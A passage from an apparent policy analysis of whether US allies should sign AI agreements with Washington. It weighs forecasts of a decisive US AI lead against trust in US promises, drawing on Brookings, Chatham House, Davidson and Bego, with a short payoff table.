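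Two governments can reject the same agreement for different reasons. In the settle-or-wait example with a 50% chance of a timely warning, the agreement costs 10 today. The table shows the most an ally should pay for it under different beliefs about the lead and about how much of the promise would be kept despite that lead.

| Chance of a decisive lead | 80% of the protection survives | 20% of the protection survives |
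| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 15 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |

A government should sign if it expects a lead and trusts Washington's promise. It should refuse if it trusts the promise but thinks a lead is only 10% likely, or if it expects a lead but thinks Washington would mostly ignore the agreement. Reports of rapid AI progress should sway a government that doubts the lead. A government that distrusts Washington would instead need better security for the promise.

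The dispute over building allied capacity is mainly about forecasts. Brookings says the opportunity will not last indefinitely, but the projects it proposes take years. Davidson advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because catching up with the United States seems very hard. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes a future more favourable to the Brookings proposals, in which military spending and national AI programmes lead to a race among more countries. If Bego is right, an allied programme has time to make a difference, and each ally keeps more leverage while it waits.

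Trust matters more when choosing between Chatham House's alignment option and Brookings' advice to keep alternatives. Chatham House declines to say which of its possible futures is most likely, and alignment is attractive in most of them if the superpower keeps its word. Brookings expects Washington to put its own interests first, so it advises against relying on any single supplier. The dates may explain part of the difference, since Chatham House published in February 2026, four months before the June order, and Brookings published in September.

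Davidson's position combines the two kinds of doubt. A formal agreement might be enough while the United States still needed its allies, but Davidson expects a US lead so large that even a friendly government could later change its mind without consequences. The plan therefore includes kill switches and limits built into the AI as well as contracts. Someone who trusted Washington just as much but expected a smaller lead could reasonably settle for a contract.

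Davidson and Brookings also disagree about how Washington reacts when an ally pushes back, which neither forecasts nor trust would settle. The evidence from 2026 is thin. The White House soon dropped its demand to review models before British testers did, but it has kept up its pressure over the digital services tax for much longer. One difference may be that Britain's testing is useful to the United States, while the tax only takes money from American companies.
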